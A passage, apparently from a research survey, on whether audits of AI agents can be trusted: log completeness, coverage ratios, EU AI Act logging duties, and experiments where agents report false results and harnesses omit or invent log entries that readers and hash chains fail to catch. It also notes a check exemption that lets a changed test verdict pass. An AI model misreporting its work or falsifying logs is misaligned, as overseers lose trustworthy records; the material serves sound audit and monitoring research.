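Supporting a claim requires much more. If the agent could always have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing any independent record that the rule reads, a sound rule can never return "supported". In any world where the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. In any world where the claim is true, the agent could have taken one more violating action and the audited party could have left it out of its log. The rule would then read the same records, but the claim would be false, so by the lemma the only sound verdict is "undecidable". An auditor who reads only the agent's log is always in this position. She needs *coverage*, meaning evidence from outside the audited party that rules out an unrecorded violation.

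A similar argument applies to approvals. If the policy requires a person to approve the details of each action, the independent records must show that the person approved those details. Suppose the server records that Alvarez, an employee, approved an email to outside counsel but not which file she approved. She may have approved the file that the agent sent or a different one. The server's log is the same in both cases, and the agent's own log could be too.

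The agent's log can therefore help refute a universal claim but can never support one on its own. Under the model's assumptions, an entry recording a violation works like an admission. An entry recording compliance may be equally true, but it does not show what the log left out.

The asymmetry comes from the word "every". If the firm instead claimed that the agent sent at least one approved email in March, one matched email would support the claim, while refuting it would require complete records. The firm's wording therefore determines whether the claim or its denial will be hard to establish.

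### Why a signed log is not enough

A signed log can still be missing events. The signature protects *integrity*, meaning that the record has not changed since it was written, but operators often offer it as proof of *completeness*, meaning that the record contains every event of the stated kind and period. Financial auditors likewise test separately whether recorded events occurred and whether the books contain every event.

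Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot make up for missing coverage. If an agent never logs an email, the entries it does log, their signatures and the checkpoint are the same whether or not it sent the email, so everything verifies either way. An outside checkpoint can expose the later deletion of an entry, but not the absence of one that was never logged. In practice as well, a harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 records that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made it falsify in *Hearsay*.

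Arslan Brömme's evidence model, in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, helps to keep these properties apart. For each mechanism it gives the claim that the mechanism can support, the assumption behind it and what it leaves open. Some of its entries are:

| Mechanism | Claim it can support | Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The record still matches its digest | The record survives, and everyone computes the digest in the same way | Whether the record is true or complete |
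| Outside anchor | The digest existed by a certain time | Others can check the anchor for themselves | When exactly the event took place |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the named signer, who has kept it safe | Whether the signer was honest |
| Sequence numbers | The records declare a certain order | Somebody controls the numbering, and gaps are visible | What caused what, and what happened in parallel |
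| Logger | An event passed through the logging path | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | Whether the logger captured every relevant event |
| Check against expected events | Somebody compared the log with a list of required events | The list does not come from the agent | Events that are not on the list |

Only the last check looks for events that the log omits, and it depends on having a good list.

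Signatures are still useful. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, and they treat integrity as the foundation for everything else. If anyone could have edited the gateway's log, it would be of little use for checking the agent's. But stronger integrity protection does not make a log more complete.

### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

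These results show what support cannot do without. They do not guarantee it, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For the March claim, three further premises would be enough under their model:

1. Every email with an attachment that the agent sends to an outside address must pass the gateway, and the gateway's log is complete for March.
2. Each entry in that log shows whether the agent sent the email, and gives the recipient and the attachment's digest.
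3. For each of the agent's emails, the server's log contains a grant that was valid at the time of sending, names that recipient and digest, and has a signed-in person's earlier approval.

These records are possible only if every email in scope met P-7. But no log can establish the first premise. If the agent sent a file from a webmail site, neither the gateway nor the server would record it. To establish that premise, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the firm's network settings and the results of attempts to send a file without going through the gateway.

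### The March claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the March claim. They constructed the case and ran no agent, so it illustrates the reasoning but provides no measurements. The case has five states, and the auditor has different evidence in each. The permissible sentences below follow from their findings.

| State and evidence | Verdict | Strongest permissible sentence | What would settle the rest |
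|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable | The agent could email any domain, and its configuration included an approval step. | Records of what it sent in March |
| B. Three logs that agree about email tx-19 | This email met P-7; March claim still open | The agent sent tx-19 under a grant that Alvarez had approved for that recipient and file. | A match for every other delivery |
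| C. A chat confirmation and a delivery for tx-23, with no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted | The agent sent tx-23 to an outside address without a grant. | Nothing more is necessary |
| D. No grant reference for tx-31, and a gap in the server's log | Undecidable for this email | The surviving records contain no grant for tx-31, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | The lost log |
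| E. A valid signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email | The gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent's log lists three. | A gateway record of which program sent the fourth |

State A concerns what the agent could do. The configuration would be the same if the agent had sent no emails in March, or if somebody had switched off the approval step for an afternoon.

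In state B, the server logged Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the file's digest match in all three logs. These entries are strong evidence about one email, and would still be evidence about it if every other record disappeared.

State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. On 6 March the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, and the agent then sent a file to a press address. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, which had issued none. The verdict establishes a breach of P-7 but does not establish what Alvarez intended, so it holds even if, as the firm may object, she clicked "confirm" and meant it. If the firm thinks a click should be enough, it can change the policy for future months.

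In state D, the lost log prevents a verdict on one email. It could also make the March claim in state C undecidable again, if the lost hour fell within the time when someone could have issued a grant for tx-23, because the server's log would then be incomplete for that period. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that the log is complete for the period relevant to state C, but in a real audit somebody would have to check.

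State E contains a valid signed log and a fourth email that the log doesn't mention. The server has no grant for that email, so it looks like a violation, but people can also use the agent's account. If a colleague sent the email by hand, it falls outside a claim about what the agent sent. Or the agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, or the log may have dropped the entry. The auditor should report the discrepancy and ask for a record that identifies the sender.

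### The coverage ratio

Brömme proposes a simple measure of how much a log has missed. Let N_expected be the number of events that somebody had to record under a rule laid down independently of the log. Let M be the number of those events for which the auditor finds at least one validated record, counting duplicates once. The coverage ratio is

C = M / N_expected.

Suppose the firm requires every email the gateway delivers for the agent to have an entry in the agent's log. The gateway delivered 40 emails for the agent in March, and the auditor finds matching entries for 38, so C = 38/40 = 0.95.

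If she instead takes the denominator from the agent's log, which lists 38 emails, the ratio is 38/38 = 1. If the agent had left half its emails out of the log, the correct ratio would be 20/40 = 0.5, but she would still get 20/20 = 1. A ratio calculated this way is 1 whatever the agent omits, because each omitted email is missing from both numbers.

Someone must still decide what to include in an independent denominator. In state E, C is 3/4 if the agent sent the fourth email and 3/3 if a colleague did.

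If all 38 logged emails had grants and the auditor cannot check the other two, she can say only that at least 38 of the 40 complied. The ratio of 0.95 does not mean that the claim is 95 per cent supported. She shouldn't assume that the missing two resemble the rest, since an agent or operator with something to hide would leave out the emails that lacked grants.

Brömme stresses that C = 1 does not prove completeness either. A file sent through webmail would change neither M nor N_expected. The ratio also counts entries without assessing their contents. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure how many actions appear in a record and how many of the necessary fields survive for each. A log that lists all 40 emails without their recipients has full coverage but does not help check the emails against their grants.

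### If a log can contain invented entries

In the model, the audited party can omit actions from the record but cannot invent them. In practice, a faulty harness might log an email that the mail program refused to send, and a dishonest operator could invent entries.

If the records can include invented entries, the lemma still holds, because its proof does not depend on who writes the records. The limits on support also hold, because the pairs of worlds behind them remain possible. But one recorded exception is no longer enough to refute a claim, because an action recorded only in the agent's log may never have happened.

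This affects the March case. In state C, the gateway's log proves that an email left the firm from the agent's account. The evidence that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the same account, is the agent's own entry. If that entry could be fabricated, state C becomes undecidable until the gateway can identify the sender. An operator has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself, so the original verdict is still reasonable, but it rests on that judgement as well as on the records.

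Operators have a better motive to invent compliant actions. Suppose a firm claims that at least 95 per cent of its agent's emails had approval, when the true figure is 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. By adding 40 invented emails with invented approvals, the firm could report 76 out of 80, or 95 per cent.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a preprint, describes a way to check an agent's log against what happened to the files and other objects the agent can change. The check compares the changes that took place between the start and end of a run with the log entries for approved actions that succeeded. The log passes only if the two lists match by operation and target, with the same number of each. A change without a matching entry means that the log omitted something, and an entry without a matching change means that the log records something that did not happen.

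In the preprint, however, the agent's runtime supplies both lists, so a runtime that falsified both consistently would pass. For the March emails, the second list should come from the gateway, which would have no deliveries to match the 40 invented entries.

### If the independent writer errs

Gateways and servers also introduce errors. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) describe four ways a sequence of events can be corrupted on its way to a monitor: an event goes missing, changes into another, swaps places with its neighbour or appears twice. Each affects the March claim differently.

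If the gateway loses an entry, the evidence of a violation may be lost with it, so "supported" is no longer a reliable verdict. A refutation based on a surviving entry still holds. If the server loses a grant, a properly approved email looks like a violation. A corrupted recipient field can create a false violation or hide a real one. A duplicate doesn't affect the claim, but it will make a count wrong unless the count allows for duplicates.

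The order of events matters because P-7 requires approval before sending. For tx-19, the timestamps in the two logs show the approval four seconds before the delivery. If the server's clock was running five seconds slow, the approval came after the delivery.

In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister define a *trustworthy verdict* as one that is certain to be correct even if a fault of a given kind has altered the record. They show that a verdict that is trustworthy under one such fault is trustworthy under any number of them. An auditor who wants to know how much her verdict depends on the gateway can therefore ask how losing a single entry would affect that verdict.

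One lost entry could make a verdict of "supported" wrong. If the gateway can miss an email, it could have missed a violation, and the lemma applies again. Under a strict reading, no universal claim about a real system would be "supported". The practical solution is to state the condition with the verdict: the records support the March claim, provided that the gateway's log for March is accurate and complete. A reader can then ask what evidence there is for the condition. A second independent log would strengthen that evidence, but less so if both logs are on the same storage and could fail together.

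Brömme warns that an AI agent doing the auditing can also produce a signed and anchored finding that misrepresents the records it read. He recommends giving the auditing agent separate keys and a separate capture path, and having people regularly check samples of its findings against the underlying records. He concedes that collecting evidence about the audit may only move the problem up a level.

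### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not require an independent writer for any system, so a firm could comply with only the agent's own log, which can never support a universal claim.

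The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duty only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Article 12 therefore did not apply to the firm's emails in March 2026, and it may never apply to them, because whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

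Retention is another weak point. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act requires firms to keep only the logs they control, and for at least six months, whereas technical documentation must remain available for ten years. If the six-month rule had applied to the 6 March email, the firm could have deleted the log in September without breaching it.

Scholars disagree about how much Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. Janssen reads the article more narrowly and thinks a bare log may satisfy part of the duty. He puts more weight on Article 14, which covers human oversight, and argues that records cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight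 was possible unless they show whether a person was able to intervene. On either reading, a firm still has to show that its log contains the facts its claim depends on.

Technical standards may fill some of the gap. The public enquiry on the European draft standard for AI logging, prEN 18229-1, ended on 20 August 2026, and the draft was still awaiting approval in late September. Zhao and colleagues had not been able to read the draft. They want guidance to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to have operators routinely compare the two records. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record would contain only the fields that the decision rule needs.

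## Experiments on agents' reports and logs

The proofs concern what can be determined from records in principle. Experiments on how often agents and their harnesses leave false or incomplete accounts in practice are recent and small. An agent's work usually leaves two accounts, the agent's own report at the end of a task (such as "done, and all tests pass") and the log that the harness writes during the run.

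### Reports of finished work

Chen's preprint *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes how agents that carry out machine-learning research can misreport their results. An agent may report an accuracy of 94.3 per cent when its results file contains 76.2, or report that training succeeded when the log shows that the computer ran out of memory. Chen's software holds back any claim of success that lacks evidence a program can check.

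Before any code runs, the agents write an *evidence contract*, which names the run, the files and measurements it will produce, and the status it must reach. All three agents on the team that does the work must accept the contract at an *approval gate*. They should reject one that contains a placeholder such as "TBD" instead of a run identifier. After the run, a *verification gate* queries MLflow, a program for recording experiments, to check that the run exists, that it finished, and that the promised files are there. It checks the measurements only if the contract requires it.

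Chen ran eight tasks once in each of three set-ups, always with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks took between two and eight minutes.

| Set-up | Claims that Chen counts as false | Tasks verified |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agent to criticise its own work, no gates | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 | 5 or 6 (the preprint gives both) |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 | 7, with one blocked at the approval gate |

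None of the three rows measures how often a report was false. In the set-up without gates, logging to MLflow was optional, so an agent that trained a model and saved it somewhere else would count the same as an agent that did nothing. The first row shows at most that, in one attempt at each of eight tasks, the agent reported success and left no evidence in MLflow. Those reports were unsupported, but some of them may have been true.

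In the second row, the gate returned a failure for both of the claims that Chen counts against it. In one task the agent promised eight measurements and logged five. In the other it gave a placeholder as its run identifier and never saved its output files to MLflow. Chen defines a hallucination as a task that the system marks as a verified success although the evidence check fails. By that definition the count should apparently be zero, the same as with both gates. The approval gate's contribution in these two cases was to reject a bad contract before the agent used computing time on it.

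The zero in the last row follows from the design, because the check that decides whether a claim was false makes the same queries as the verification gate. Any claim that passes the gate will therefore pass the check. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The query does give the same answer every time, but the agent may behave differently on another attempt at the same task and leave different evidence. The preprint also describes one task inconsistently, as training an image model in one place and as generating synthetic data in another.

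Even a verified claim doesn't show that the work is done. The agent's own code sends the entries to MLflow, so the evidence comes from the audited party. Chen calls the check tamper-resistant because nobody can obtain a run identifier without logging a run. But an agent could log a run with an empty file called "model.pt", and the run would pass a check that looks for the file's name. The gates establish that a finished run exists and contains files with the right names. That is much more than an unchecked "done" establishes, and the eight tasks took only 26 minutes with both gates, compared with 24 without any.

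To measure false completion reports, an experimenter would have to count the reports, test each result in a way the agent cannot influence, and separate false reports from unsupported ones. The choice of test also matters, because a report that "all tests pass" can be true of code that the software's maintainers would not accept. *DEMM-Bench*, a preprint on audit evidence (Solozobov, 2026), cites a study in which maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the scores from automated tests.

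### Sixteen frameworks and one log with gaps

An auditor who doubts an agent's report will look at the harness's log. In *Hearsay* (November 2026 version, also a preprint), Dai and colleagues ask whether someone who wasn't present at a run can check that log. They take the title from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did.

An initial review of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log to which the software only adds entries, and one of these computes a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

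A language model gave these verdicts and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen projects and partial credit on the last, where people who judged the disagreement blind sided with the first model. Dai and colleagues report no human check of the other fifteen. Two people also re-judged a sample of verdicts about other features and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33, just short of the 80 per cent that Dai and colleagues had set in advance, so the preprint makes no claims about those features. The audit left out Claude Code because its source is not public, and four of the sixteen projects had seen almost no development in the past year. The audit therefore supports the preprint's conclusion that no deployed framework has a second writer only for these sixteen, at the versions examined.

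To test how much assurance a harness's own seal provides, the team modified the coding tool aider to falsify its log as it ran. In fourteen runs, it left out the model's reply. In fourteen others, it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming to have re-run all the tests and seen them pass. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected from the proof that a sealed log can be incomplete.

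The team also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection in its log. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the saved logs omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs. The logs with missing calls still look complete and orderly, and every entry in them is true.

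By the count Dai and colleagues applied to all their runs, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 logs were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A firm that has checked its harness's log with one model therefore shouldn't assume that the log will be as complete with another. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered logs were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

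### What readers can tell from a log

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues gave five coding harnesses (aider, SWE-agent, cline, opencode and mini-swe-agent) fourteen faults to fix. Eight use small programs and synthetic data to recreate failures from real incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. Each harness had two attempts at each fault, of at most seven minutes each. There were 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which was tested on only three of the harnesses.

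Language models from three vendors then read the logs, one run at a time. Each reader also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the changes to the code at the end, both recorded by the benchmark itself. The reader had to say what steps the agent took, what fault the agent addressed and whether anyone had altered the log, and to quote the passages that supported each answer.

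A program located every quotation and labelled it by author. A quotation counts as *corroborated* if it comes from anything except the agent's words. This standard is generous because it includes tool output that the harness recorded and could have changed. A quotation is *witnessed* only if the text comes from outside the harness. In one log, a tool's output confirms that a test file has not changed, and the agent's next message adds that all checks pass. Of these two, only the tool's output counts as corroborated.

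The table gives the results for the runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the log | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Quotations corroborated, by the program's labels | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Quotations corroborated, by the reader's own labels | 87% | 96% | 94% |
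| Quotations witnessed | 22% | 16% | 16% |
| Called an altered log altered | 49% | 85% | 49% |
| Called an unaltered log altered | 5% | 42% | 20% |

Readers with the log named the fault far more often than readers with only the finished code. The exact rate is less certain because the three grader models disagreed, individually marking 97, 72 and 91 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's answers as right. The table counts an answer as right when at least two of them marked it so. The log also wasn't the only source of right answers, since Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64 per cent of runs when given only the benchmark's two items.

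All three readers overrated their evidence. The shares of quotations they called corroborated were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher than the shares the program found to be corroborated. Between 4 and 15 per cent of quotations, depending on the reader, did not appear anywhere in the material. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would again overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30.

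The size of the gap depends on the program's labels, which are open to dispute. Five people agreed with 82 of 100 sampled labels, while two language models agreed with 72 and 68. In most of the people's disagreements, the program had located a passage that they failed to find. In the other eight, they would have downgraded seven quotations and upgraded one, which would widen the gap slightly. The labels would have to be wrong far more often than this to explain a gap of 46 or 55 points, but the 18-point gap is less certain.

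Auditors therefore need to check a model's answer about a run separately from its explanation of why that answer is justified. The phrase "confirmed by the log" in an audit report may be based on a sentence in which the agent praised its own work.

### Noticing an altered log

To test whether readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and used a script to make one change in each copy. The script left out an entry, rewrote one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or added an entry for something that never happened. To make the changes hard to detect, they first showed both versions side by side to Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the three readers, and revised the script. After five rounds, the model picked the altered copy 57.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A DeepSeek model given the same test picked it 61 per cent of the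 time, so some traces of the script remained.

Gemini had the highest detection rate, labelling 85 per cent of the altered copies as altered, but it also mislabelled 42 per cent of the untouched originals. Claude Sonnet 5 detected only 49 per cent of the altered copies but rarely raised a false alarm. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives about 43.5 percentage points for each model. The two were therefore about equally good at telling altered logs from originals, and Gemini was more likely to label a log altered.

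The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers. Suppose someone altered ten of a hundred logs. At the measured rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five altered logs and five clean ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini would flag eight or nine altered logs and about 38 clean ones, so more than four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

Twenty human volunteers did no better. Three read each copy, and by majority they noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the clean logs. Claude Sonnet 5 found larger changes no easier to notice than small ones.

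Claude Sonnet 5's answers depended on how the question was worded. When the team asked directly whether aider's falsified logs were faithful, the model rejected all fourteen that included the invented sentence about passing tests, because the logs contained no output from such tests. When the team asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's report in all fourteen cases. It had more trouble with omissions, rejecting seven of the fourteen logs with a missing reply but also five of thirteen honest ones, so an auditor could learn very little from its suspicion.

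### Comparing two records in both directions

A harness can write anything in its own log, but it must call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues used separate programs to log both activities. One sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. The other logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Together they produce a *ledger* that the harness cannot alter. The ledger is an independent record in the sense used in the earlier proofs, as long as whoever runs it is honest.

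Giving the readers the ledger hardly helped them. On the runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5, the rate at which they named the fault changed by at most two percentage points. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent said them. The team therefore had a program make the comparison instead.

The program splits both records into units, such as one message, the details of one tool call or one tool's output. Let L be the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's log. The program then lists two differences:

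- L \ R, the units in the ledger that the log lacks, which point to omissions;
- R \ L, the units in the log that never appeared in the ledger, which point to inventions and rewrites.

Suppose the ledger L contains units *a*, *b* and *c*, and the log R contains *a*, *c′* and *d*, where *c′* is a changed version of *c*. Then L \ R is {*b*, *c*} and R \ L is {*c′*, *d*}. The harness left out *b*, added *d* and changed *c*, so *c* appears in the first set and *c′* in the second. Checking only L \ R would miss *d*. In aider's case, that check would have found the missing replies but not the invented sentence about the tests.

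The preprint reports five tests of this method on altered logs. The last column of the table covers only the *reverse check*, which lists R \ L.

| Logs | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider, falsifying its own log during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original log at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
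| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The conditions in the second row favour the method, because the team wrote the rules on those same logs and let the program compare each altered copy with its original. An auditor has one log, no original to compare it with, and rules that somebody wrote before seeing that log.

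The stricter figure for the last row would be 47 of 56. The scoring script that the team had registered beforehand couldn't read the format of opencode's logs properly, so it found only three of the eight omissions in them. It found all eight after the team changed how it decoded the files. The correction seems sound, but the team made it after seeing the result, and they list the original prediction as missed. They report missed predictions throughout. Of the 59 predictions registered for the later experiments, 45 held, and an appendix reports the rest.

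### The false alarms in the held-out test

The reverse check raises false alarms because a harness legitimately logs some text that the model never sees. The most common example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness logs but doesn't send back to the model because the run ends first. The ledger therefore has no matching message. A program that flagged every such entry would raise a false alarm on almost every log, so it needs a list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues define these exemptions by an entry's place in the log, never by its content.

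The team held out the DeepSeek runs while writing the rules, and named three kinds of exemption before testing the check on them. With those exemptions, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. SWE-agent's final outputs caused 27 of these false flags. The team had foreseen that problem for cline but had not written the exemption to cover SWE-agent. After they extended it and added others, they ran the check again and it flagged one log.

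Neither number predicts what would happen with new logs. The 37 includes a fault that was easy to repair. The 1 is too favourable, because exemptions written for particular false alarms will remove those alarms whether or not the exemptions suit the next batch. A developer who published only the 1 would be overclaiming, even if it turned out to be accurate.

Dai and colleagues tested the reverse check on fresh data. They fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run and published a digest of the file containing them, so that anyone could confirm it hadn't changed. The check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. This removes the suspicion that they had fitted the exemptions to the answers, though it doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of zero. They also showed that the check wasn't too lax to flag anything, since it flagged all 199 unaltered logs that they compared with the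 ledger of a different run.

"No false alarms" does not mean that every unaltered log passed. The check in the other direction correctly flagged 15 of the 84 logs that the team had not altered, all from SWE-agent, because they lacked tool calls that the model had made.

The exemptions also weaken the check. One of the two alterations that the program missed changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a test's final output, which the check skips because of an exemption. Few entries would matter more to an auditor. The part of the ledger that tracks processes gives some protection, since it records whether the test program exited with an error, but not what it printed.

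The same part of the ledger also caught a harness that falsified what the model saw. In fourteen runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change any failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log, so the ledger of messages contained the false result too. Eleven of these runs had a failing result to change. The exit codes revealed the change in all eleven and raised no false alarms in fourteen runs without falsification. An operator who recorded only the traffic with the model would have missed all eleven. The team also had a model that knew the rules try to get false entries past the checks. The model found one weakness, which the team then repaired.

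All this still depends on trusting the operator, who could rewrite the ledger. For the 84 runs, the team obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they added the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. For the remaining calls, a client who distrusts the operator has no independent copy to check the ledger against.

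Storage and delay are unlikely to be the obstacle. The ledger must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, though the team's version, which stores some files repeatedly, held 2.78 times as much. The program between the harness and the model delayed each call by roughly a thousandth of a second.

### Checks that only ask whether a log exists

Few auditors will have a ledger. Many will instead check something easier, such as whether the system keeps a trace of its decisions or whether its records follow the right format. Solozobov tested checks of this kind on 64 cases, none of them from a real system.

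He began with an invented decision by an agent, specifying the person it acted for, the policy, the action and the outcome. A program then wrote such decisions in eight record formats, among them signed delegation tokens, a graph of where data came from, and the log of a firewall for tool calls. For each format it produced one complete version and seven damaged ones, for a total of 64 cases. Only the eight complete cases count as sufficient, meaning that their records contain the answer to every question that matters to the decision, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy.

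The next table shows how three simple checks did on each version. "Wrong" means the check marked all eight cases as sufficient when they were not.

| Version | What the program took away or changed | "There is a trace" | "There is a ledger" | "The format is valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| Missing delegation | Who authorised the agent | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
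| Missing policy | The rules that applied | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conflicting identity | Made records disagree about who acted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Missing context | Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Final only | Everything before the final action | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Partial graph | Some of the links between records | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Artifact only | All runtime records, leaving documents | Right | Right | Wrong |

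The check for a trace marked 56 of the 64 cases sufficient, and 48 of those verdicts were wrong. The check for a valid format had the same totals but made different mistakes. The check for a ledger marked 40 cases sufficient, 32 of them wrongly. Marking every case sufficient would have produced 56 wrong verdicts, so the first two checks were only slightly better than no check.

Solozobov's overclaim rate of 75 per cent, or 48 errors in 64 cases, reflects how he built the cases. Six of the seven kinds of damage leave a trace in place, and each occurs in eight formats, so the check was bound to make 6 × 8 = 48 errors. The format made no difference to any result, so the 64 cases amount to eight cases repeated eight times. A different choice of damage would have produced a different rate. The cases show that a trace can exist, and a file can be valid, while nobody can tell from it who authorised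 the action. As Solozobov says, they don't show how common such gaps are.

Two stricter checks produced no false claims of sufficiency. One required four kinds of document to be present together, and the other ran a validator written for the format in question. Both accepted the eight complete cases and rejected the other 56. Every kind of damage in the set happened to break something that the validators check for, so these results can't show that a good validator solves the problem. Solozobov warns that a validator can pass a well-formed graph that contains no policy, but this didn't happen in any of his cases.

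Real logs have unintended gaps. Some SWE-agent logs were missing tool calls but looked orderly and complete, and a validator for that format would presumably have accepted them. To reject them, it would have needed another source of information about which calls the model made.

A check can also avoid every overclaim by always answering "insufficient". Solozobov therefore also counts how often each check rejects a sufficient case, but with only eight such cases, all of them undamaged, that count is a weak safeguard. His own scoring program answers "insufficient" unless the evidence satisfies its rules, and it too made no false claims of sufficiency. But when it had to judge each property separately, it was right only 56 per cent of the time, and only 25 per cent of the time about what the action was. Zhao and colleagues want an auditor who can't decide a claim to name the missing record,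 and this program would often have named the wrong one.

The rules that describe the damage also determine the right answers, so the answer key involved no human judgement. Two runs of those rules agreed perfectly, as expected when the same program runs twice. No one has tested whether human auditors would agree on what counts as enough evidence of a policy or an authority.

### Short runs and planted faults

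The 84 GPT-5.5 runs averaged about eight model calls each. An agent that works for several hours may make hundreds, and with each call the harness could lose an entry or the check could raise a false alarm. If each call independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be less than 1 per cent in a run of eight calls and about 55 per cent in a run of 800. A per-log rate measured on short tasks therefore can't be applied to long ones.

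All five harnesses in Dai and colleagues' study write software, and a single team ran them in a closed environment with one monitored exit. A process monitor provides good evidence there, because coding agents mostly start programs and change files. For the firm whose agent sends emails, the monitor could show that the mail program ran, but the firm would need evidence from the gateway to establish what was sent out and to whom.

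The rates also depend on which faults the script planted. In the DeepSeek logs it planted 44 omissions, 43 inventions and 28 rewrites, a mixture that nobody has observed in practice. Nearly all the faults that arose on their own were omissions by one harness, and the comparison did worse on them. It reported 29 of the 30 omissions planted in the GPT-5.5 logs, but flagged only 15 of the 19 SWE-agent logs from which the harness had dropped a tool call. The experiments show that a harness can falsify a log and that a second record can reveal this, but they contain no evidence about how often vendors or operators attempt deliberate falsification. A firm that wants to know how its own harness errs would have to keep a second record for a while and count the differences.

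## What a number of clean test runs supports

Before releasing its agent, the firm could give it tasks that involve emailing a file to an outside address, and count how often the agent sends the file without approval. Suppose the firm runs 300 such tests and sees no failures. The agent might still fail on the next run, but a high failure rate is now implausible, and the firm can calculate how high the rate could still be.

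### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, 300 clean runs would be a freak result, with a probability of about two in ten million. At 1 per cent the probability is about 5 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 74 per cent. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean series would have had a probability below 5 per cent. The highest rate left, p_U, satisfies

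(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, so the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 84 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

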